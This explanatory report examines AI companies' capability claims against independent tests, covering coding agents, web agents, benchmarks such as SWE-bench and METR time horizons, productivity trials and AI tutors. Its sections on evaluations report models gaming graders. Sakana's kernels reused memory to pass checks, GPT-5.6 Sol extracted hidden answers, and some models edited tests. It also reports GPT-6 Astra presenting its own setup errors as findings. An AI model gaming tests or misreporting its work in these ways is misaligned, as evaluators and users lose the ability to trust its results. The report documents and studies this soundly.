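| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

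Devin's failures wasted time. It spent more than a day trying to set up an arrangement that the hosting service did not support, and made up features that didn't exist. One employee spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. The team also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, so it was hard to use Devin only where it was reliable. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that a tester at another company, Liquid AI, had a similar experience, with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212.

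These trials do not contradict Cognition's score. Answer.AI's success rate was 15%, close to the 13.86% in the launch announcement, although with 20 tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Nor is the lack of any success on existing code surprising. If Devin had a 13.86% chance on each of those nine tasks, the probability of failing all of them would be

(1 − 0.1386)⁹ ≈ 0.26.

The close match may be a coincidence, because the tasks were different from SWE-bench's and Cognition had changed Devin in the meantime. Still, the SWE-bench score would have given buyers roughly the right expectations, unlike the words "software engineer".

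### Web agents on live sites

A web agent operates a browser by clicking links and filling in forms. In early 2025, developers usually tested such agents on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. OpenAI reported that its agent Operator completed 87% of the tasks, and the makers of Browser Use, an open-source tool, reported 89%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web. They first checked 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated answers. The new test has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They ran six agents on it, starting each on the right website and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from the screenshots and the record of the agent's actions, and a third settled disagreements.

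Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the 300 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, too close to rank with so few tasks. They included Browser Use, which scored about 59 points below its makers' WebVoyager score, and SeeAct, a simple academic agent from early 2024.

WebVoyager was easy partly because a language model had written many of its tasks, and these often required little use of the website. To show this, the researchers built an agent that could only write a Google query, open one result and look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from the new test.

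The old test's grading was also lenient. WebVoyager uses a language model to judge each attempt, and this judge tended to pass attempts based on the agent's closing message, even when the agent had not done what the message described. When Xue and colleagues applied the same method to their own test, with GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched human ones on only 74% of attempts. Browser Use's reported score came from this kind of automatic judging.

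The new test therefore changed the tasks, the judging and the rule on searching at once, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed to the gap. Difficulty clearly mattered, though. On the 83 tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, Operator succeeded 83% of the time and Claude 90%, so a success rate near 90% was about right for short tasks. OpenAI's launch page also described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple and reported a score of 58% on WebArena, a harder test. Operator was weak at following exact requirements. More than half of its errors involved filters and sorting, such as choosing the wrong price range.

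Half a year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 12 models on the same 300 tasks. GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%. It is newer than Operator but scored lower, probably because the project ran its models through SeeAct and Browser Use, two harnesses built for web tasks, instead of OpenAI's own product. The harness also affected the cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% for $246 in one harness and 40.0% for $1,577 in the other, and that difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance.

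### A browser and some very fast code

Some companies have tried to impress with a single large project. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said on X that the agents had built from scratch the part that displays pages, and that the browser "kind of works".

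Cursor also released the code, but it failed to build when outsiders tried. A blogger called embedding-shapes checked the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Programmers noticed that the project used existing libraries from Servo, an open-source browser engine, to read web pages and their styling, so "from scratch" was an overstatement.

Cursor repaired the build within days and added instructions. Willison then got the browser running and found that it displayed real pages legibly, with obvious glitches. Truell's "kind of works" fairly described the repaired version, but nobody outside Cursor could have confirmed it from the code as first released. The number of lines doesn't help in judging such a project, because a million lines can include a lot of useless code.

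The Tokyo company Sakana AI made a more precise claim in February 2025, which turned out to be false. It said its agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, wrote kernels (small programs for the graphics processors that run AI models) that often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Users on X soon began testing the published examples, and one found that a kernel with a listed speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

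The fault was in Sakana's scoring program, which ran the standard code, then the new kernel, and compared their answers. Some kernels reused memory that still held the standard code's answer, so they passed the check without doing the calculation. Sakana admitted within days that its system had found a way to cheat, revised its paper, and later published a stricter test. An agent that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the fastest tends to find any such flaw, so Sakana should have checked its scoring before publishing a 100-fold speed-up.

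### Do programmers finish sooner?

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has often cited a trial in which its coding assistant, Copilot, cut programmers' time by 55.8% (Peng et al., *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). A randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 seemed to find the opposite.

| | GitHub's trial | METR's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 programmers recruited through Upwork | 16 experienced open-source developers |
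| Work | One small web server, written from nothing | 246 tasks in projects the developers knew well |
| AI tool | An early version of Copilot, which suggests code as the user types | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Random assignment | By person | By task |
| Effect on time per task | 55.8% less | 19% more |

In GitHub's trial, programmers with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes to write a small web server, and those without it took 161. The task suited Copilot because many people have written small web servers, so a language model's training data includes plenty of examples, and because the participants had no existing code to understand or keep consistent. The trial measured how fast a programmer can write standard software that passes a set of tests.

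The developers in METR's study had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The work had to meet the project's usual standards for style, testing and documentation. A developer with that much experience often knows what to change before the assistant has finished reading the code, and then has to check what it wrote. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

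METR's estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time, and about half the developers were new to Cursor. Even with these limitations, the result contradicts the idea that a 56% saving applied to such work. The developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A company that measures its product's benefit by asking customers could therefore mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

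A larger set of trials, which Cui and colleagues describe in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, falls between the two. It covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company in their ordinary jobs. Those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. In terms of time per task, that is a saving of

1 − 1/1.26 ≈ 21%,

or well under half of what GitHub's trial found. Less experienced developers gained more.

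METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable and thought the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most. The 19% slowdown in the first trial therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and not necessarily to current ones. METR's recruiting trouble also suggests that random assignment gets harder as a product becomes popular.

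### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test whether an AI system's work is as good as a professional's, but their results have differed widely.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task comes with a clear request and the files it needs. Other professionals compare the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at first with 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's models, which suggests that OpenAI did not design the test to favor its models. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

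The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects from Upwork in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the original freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

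| Published | Model | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the freelance projects. The type of work probably explains this gap better than the length of the projects. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects need skilled use of design or video software. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but its 3D model was crude. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models do no worse on projects that took people longer, so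 METR's time horizons would not fit this kind of work.

So both scores can be right, but "matches professionals on 85% of tasks" is true only of well-specified office tasks like those in GDPval. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for a different reason. It argues that a test of leading models should concentrate on fields where those models are worth their price, such as chip design, instead of choosing fields by their share of the economy. That is reasonable for tracking the most advanced uses, but GDPval's broader selection is better for judging office work in general.

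Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, or 35 successes in 218 projects. US export controls had interrupted the test at that point, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The later figure of 15.8% covers all 240 projects, 38 of which succeeded.

The rise in the table since October 2025 reflects both better models and better ways of eliciting their abilities. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety adopted stronger harnesses and added a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two models had $50. The center says the higher limit made up for Fable 5's higher prices, which is reasonable if the aim is to see what each model can do.

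*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the November scores come from Anthropic's launch comparisons. Scale's staff normally run the index's human evaluations, so Anthropic probably did not grade its own model's work. The 41.3% score matches 99 accepted projects out of 240. Chance could shift that score by about 6 points either way, far less than the 20-point lead over Opus 5.5.

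Human judges are expensive, so the center tried to replace them with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge until its decisions agreed with people's on older models, then tried it on two new ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A company that reports agent scores from an automatic judge may therefore be right about which of its models is better but far too optimistic about how much work they can finish.

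### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has run a similar test with its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand his tasks to AI agents, as he describes in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed all of them. Epoch AI says that by October the project had grown to six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could leave the task to the model.

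Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, both averaging 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical failure. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

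In the November round, no model met Epoch's standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

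The gap between the two models is probably not just luck, though the small number of tasks makes it uncertain. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks and that the difference between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would be

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points,

so a gap of 17 points would be a little over two standard errors. Epoch's tasks also reflect the taste of one research organisation, and another employer might rank the models differently.

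That month, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch's result does not refute this, since OpenAI was not describing Epoch's tasks, and a much cheaper model may be the better buy even if its work needs more correction. The claim holds only for some kinds of work, though. Kan and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering.

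Epoch's percentages also need care, because they give partial credit. A model can meet most of the requirements of every task and still finish none. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14%

of the time. At 95% per requirement the figure is 60%, so a modest rise in partial credit can produce a large rise in finished work. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern does appear elsewhere. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, sets projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the individual criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

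### False claims, narrow claims and later progress

Few of these launch claims were false when the companies made them. The exceptions were Sakana's largest reported speed-ups and Cursor's claim that its browser was built from scratch. Cognition's video also did not show the job the client had posted. Outsiders could expose all three problems by examining published material, without running new experiments.

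No outside test showed that Devin's 13.86%, Operator's 87% or GitHub's 55.8% was wrong. Each figure described a narrow set of tasks, and readers were wrong to apply it to all programming or all use of the web. The companies encouraged this mistake with phrases such as "AI software engineer", even when the details were publicly available. Buyers needed to know how closely the tested tasks resembled their own, and discounting the score by a few points would not have helped with that.

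Later systems have overcome many of the specific failures. The Liquid AI tester returned to Devin after four months and was much happier. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using it to having three to five interns per engineer, but reports that it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. Newer models have since solved most of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, reported in March 2026, is 92.8%, about what Browser Use's makers had reported on the easier test. Longer work at a computer remains harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary desktop software, at an estimated 40 minutes per task.

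Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, found it often as good as a human expert and wrote that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain where it falls short (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026).

Models have made less progress at judging whether their own work is good enough. In Epoch's November test, they relied on first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety added its critic because it had found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. Even with Fable 5.2, judges rejected nearly three in five of the freelance projects.

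## What is a score worth when the test leaks or the model cheats?

People judge every project in the Remote Labor Index, but most coding benchmarks rely on automatic checks. These checks can pass a model that reproduces an answer from its training data (contamination) or exploits a flaw in the test without doing the task (test cheating). A company and an independent tester who run the same check may then agree on a score that overstates what the model can do.

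### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its fix has to pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the bug and one to confirm that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, then keeping 500.

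In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to do the same. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that were not in the problem description, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

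Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed only those problems would score 83.6%, not far above the record at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Contamination may explain only some of the 31 solutions, because a model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

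OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description, and Gemini recited both from little more than a problem's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the conversations for leaks. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they saw in training. It did not publish how many problems each model could recite, so the audit shows that contamination affected models from all three companies but not how many points each one gained.

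### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

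Some of the faults make a task too hard and others make it too easy. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Incomplete tests, which can pass unfinished work, were the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were inadequate or misleading. It may have guessed the missing requirements or memorized them, or the engineers may have wrongly called some tasks broken. Memorization is probably the smaller factor, because OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair.

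In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 on this benchmark, using OpenAI's own coding agent. The match is good evidence that OpenAI reported its result accurately, but not that the tasks were sound.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Cheating can distort a result far more than contamination did in these cases, as METR found when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

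METR uses 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. Estimates are common for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

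The model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may involve cheating, and several people check the flagged ones. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

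where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol did both. On one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer, and on another it found a way to learn about the hidden tests. In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR (2026) reported detecting cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness.

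The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, yet this method produces a figure about nine times that, and METR had already warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

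The usual method is easier to justify, at least for customers, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't done the work they wanted. But Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. Any cheating that the reviewers missed would inflate the figure. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another careful tester might get a different result from the same model.

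METR had no usable measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. That conclusion is plausible, but the outside assessment rested partly on the company's own results.

Sol also misbehaved outside tests. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites an OpenAI simulation based on real coding tasks from the company's employees. In about one task in 400, Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

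### How two attempts can change the answer

An invented example shows why the three estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model tries ten one-hour tasks and solves nine, so its odds of success are 9 to 1. It also tries four 16-hour tasks, solving one honestly, failing one and cheating on two.

| Treatment of the two cheats | Long tasks solved | Odds at 16 hours | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
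| Count as failure | 1 of 4 | 1:3 | 6.3 hours |
| Leave out | 1 of 2 | 1:1 | 16 hours |
| Count as success | 3 of 4 | 3:1 | 256 hours |

In METR's formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is a constant. Multiplying the task length by a given factor therefore always divides the odds by the same amount. The odds are 9:1 at one hour, so they have to fall by a factor of 9 to reach 1:1, which is where the time horizon is set.

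If the cheats count as failures, the odds of success fall from 9 at one hour to 1/3 at 16 hours, a factor of 27. The horizon is the task length at which the odds reach 1, a ninefold fall. Since 9 is 27^(2/3), the horizon is 16^(2/3), or about 6.3 hours. If the cheats count as successes, the odds fall only from 9 to 3 over the same range. Tasks must be another 16 times as long for the odds to reach 1, so the horizon is 16 × 16 = 256 hours. The scoring of two attempts changes the estimate by a factor of 40, and the 256-hour figure is for tasks 16 times as long as any the model tried.

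The same formula can even lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better. If the model in the last row had solved 99% of the one-hour tasks instead of 90%, the curve would be steeper and the estimate would drop from 256 hours to 38. In a real case, METR found that changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9.

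Forecasters can put more weight on how fast time horizons double than on any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the reanalysis did not cover cheating. If each new model cheats more than the last, the way testers score cheating will also affect the trend.

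### How often do models cheat?

In late 2025 the US government's testing center, then called CAISI, searched its own records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, describe two kinds. In the first, which CAISI calls "solution contamination", a model finds information during the test that gives away the solution. This can affect even questions written after the model was trained. In the second, grader gaming, a model satisfies the automatic marking without doing the intended task, as happened with Sakana's fast but useless kernels.

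The records were too long for people to read in full, so three language models reviewed each one, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. The models were given a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases averaging at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have succeeded.

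| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of records in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking contest problems | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, a hacking test (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

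These figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, some of which cheated more than others. All the grader gaming CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini. It passed five of 498 tasks this way, which added about one percentage point to its score.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the problem, and none succeeded. Some models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which did not help because the scoring system restores the original tests before marking.

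CAISI's low cheating rates and METR's unusable result are compatible. A few cheats spread evenly over 500 tasks barely change a percentage score, but a few on the longest tasks can determine a time horizon. Models have also changed since CAISI's review, which covered none newer than GPT-5. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered common benchmarks so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

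### What earlier agreement is worth

Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond closely match those the companies report. This is still good evidence that the companies report honestly, though it does not rule out contamination. Cheating is less of a worry on that test because a multiple-choice question gives a model without tools little to exploit.

Agent benchmarks are vulnerable to both leaks and cheating, and agreement between two scores on them means less unless both testers looked for cheating. Testers may also follow different rules without realising it. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's instructions did not specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from other testers' published records.

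Contamination also distorts comparisons over time. A newer model is more likely to have been trained on an old benchmark, so part of its lead over an older model may come from that training. OpenAI gave this as a reason for no longer treating gains on SWE-bench Verified as progress in real software work.

### How well the remedies work

Testers can respond that these problems are known and that they can reduce them by keeping questions private, reviewing records of the model's work and rewriting faulty tasks. The evidence supports each of these measures, but none deals with both problems on its own.

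Private questions help prevent and detect contamination. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, which suggests contamination had little effect on those models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR thought the results looked legitimate because the model is especially good at that type of task. So a gap between results on public and private tasks doesn't prove contamination, though it is a reason to investigate.

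Keeping tasks private does not stop cheating. Most of the tasks Sol attempted were private, and it cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment rather than recalling answers.

Reviewing records catches cheating, and publishing them lets other people look for it too. When users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that agents could find later repairs in a project's history, they were able to use the public records to assess the effect on the leaderboard. Review can also reveal faults that lower scores. The UK's AI Security Institute found that several agents often gave up on hard tasks, and that about 30% of their messages contained some form of the claim that the task was impossible. But a reviewer who finds a cheat still does not know whether the model could have done the task honestly, and METR was left with three answers after carefully reviewing Sol's attempts.

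Restricting what a model can reach during a test can lower its score. The data company Scale AI found that models had been looking up answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and that blocking the site reduced their performance by about 15%. But restrictions may also block legitimate help, such as software documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run fully offline, while hacking tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions to state the rules more clearly, which reduced false alarms in its reviews. However, CAISI has not published cheating rates from before and after the changes.

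Rewriting tasks mainly removes the flaws that testers already know about. In January METR revised 53 tasks and removed 15, partly because some were easy to cheat on. Five months later Sol exploited so many of the remaining flaws that METR could not measure its time horizon. SWE-bench Verified was a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, and the engineers who selected its problems in 2024 missed faults that OpenAI later found in an audit.

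METR has since added new kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update, covers abilities relevant to AI research and describes them as getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. A model cannot pass such a task by exploiting a bug in the marking software, but human marking is slow and relies on judgement.

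Good new tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based that judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and a single task, a contest to train a small language model quickly.

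## Did AI tutors raise learning as much as their makers said?

Makers of AI tutors promise that students will learn more. Benchmark scores can't confirm this, because a model may solve every problem in a textbook and still teach nothing, for instance if students copy its answers. The right check is a randomised trial that ends with both groups taking the same exam without AI. The largest independent trial so far found a far smaller gain than the maker had predicted, and the AI may have contributed little of it.

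### How researchers measure a gain in learning

Exams differ from trial to trial, so researchers usually report an effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. If students with a tutor average 73 points, students without one average 70, and the SD is 15, the effect size is

(73 − 70) / 15 = 0.20 SD.

If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift a student from the middle of the group to the 58th percentile.

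The size of an effect in standard deviations (SD) depends on which students' scores are used to calculate the SD. In the trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor described below, students in the program gained an extra 0.76 points per term on a standard math test. That is 0.050 SD if the researchers use the spread of scores in the control group, but 0.040 SD if they use the spread among all students in the schools. Scores varied less in the control group because it contained only students who were behind in math.

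Comparisons between different tests are even less reliable. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* draws on 197 studies of early reading in low- and middle-income countries. Reading one more word per minute corresponded to anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study. A difference between 0.2 SD in one trial and 0.3 SD in another may therefore mean very little.

### The two-sigma promise

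In 1984 Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring improved students' performance by two standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. He called the result the "two sigma problem" because schools could not afford a tutor for every student. Sal Khan, founder of the online-learning nonprofit Khan Academy, cited Bloom's figure in a 2023 talk about AI tutors. Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk* presents AI as the solution to Bloom's problem and repeats Khan's prediction of "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen".

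Later research on human tutors found much smaller effects than Bloom did. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites reviews of randomised trials that put the average effect at about 0.3 SD, less than a sixth of Bloom's figure. A gain of that size would take an average student to the 62nd percentile. An AI tutor could match a typical human tutor and still raise learning far less than promised.

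Educational software had a more modest record before chatbots. According to Oreopoulos and Low, trials of math practice programs generally find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. These include a large trial of Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program, by the research institute RAND.

### Developers' studies and independent ones

Companies that sell educational products often run or pay for trials of them. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this affects results, using the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of high-quality education research.

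The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an early draft of Wolf's analysis, which covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies of reading and math programs. A study counted as a developer study if the product's inventors, distributors or their employees took part in it or commissioned it. On average, the developer studies found gains 70% larger than the independent ones did. The gap remained when Wolf looked separately at different program types, age groups and study sizes.

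Developers might have better products, so the researchers also compared studies of the same product. The draft had 18 programs with both kinds of study, and the developers' results were about 80% higher. In their summary of the published paper, Wolf and colleagues said the developers' results were 1.7 times the others for the same program. Better products therefore can't explain most of the gap, although the two kinds of study may still have involved different schools or students.

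The researchers did not establish the cause, but they found some evidence that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished. Wolf suspects that a company will call a failed trial a "pilot" and not publish it. One developer study dropped some students from the treatment group after random assignment, which can leave mostly those who were doing well. Developers may also write their own tests, which can match what the product teaches more closely than a state exam does, so a gain on them may not show up on other tests.

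A buyer could divide a developer's effect size by 1.7, which would reduce 0.25 standard deviations to about 0.15. This rule is rough because the ratio is an average from products that predate today's chatbots. The correction is still much larger than a benchmark score usually needs; a score of 80% that should be 75% is only about 7% too high. A teaching effect is a small difference between two groups, so a bias that is small compared with the spread of students' scores can nearly double it.

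### The 5 percent problem

A company can also report gains only for students who used its product as recommended. Laurence Holt examined this practice in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. Khan Academy recommended at least 30 minutes of use a week, and only 4.7% of the students in its study did that much.

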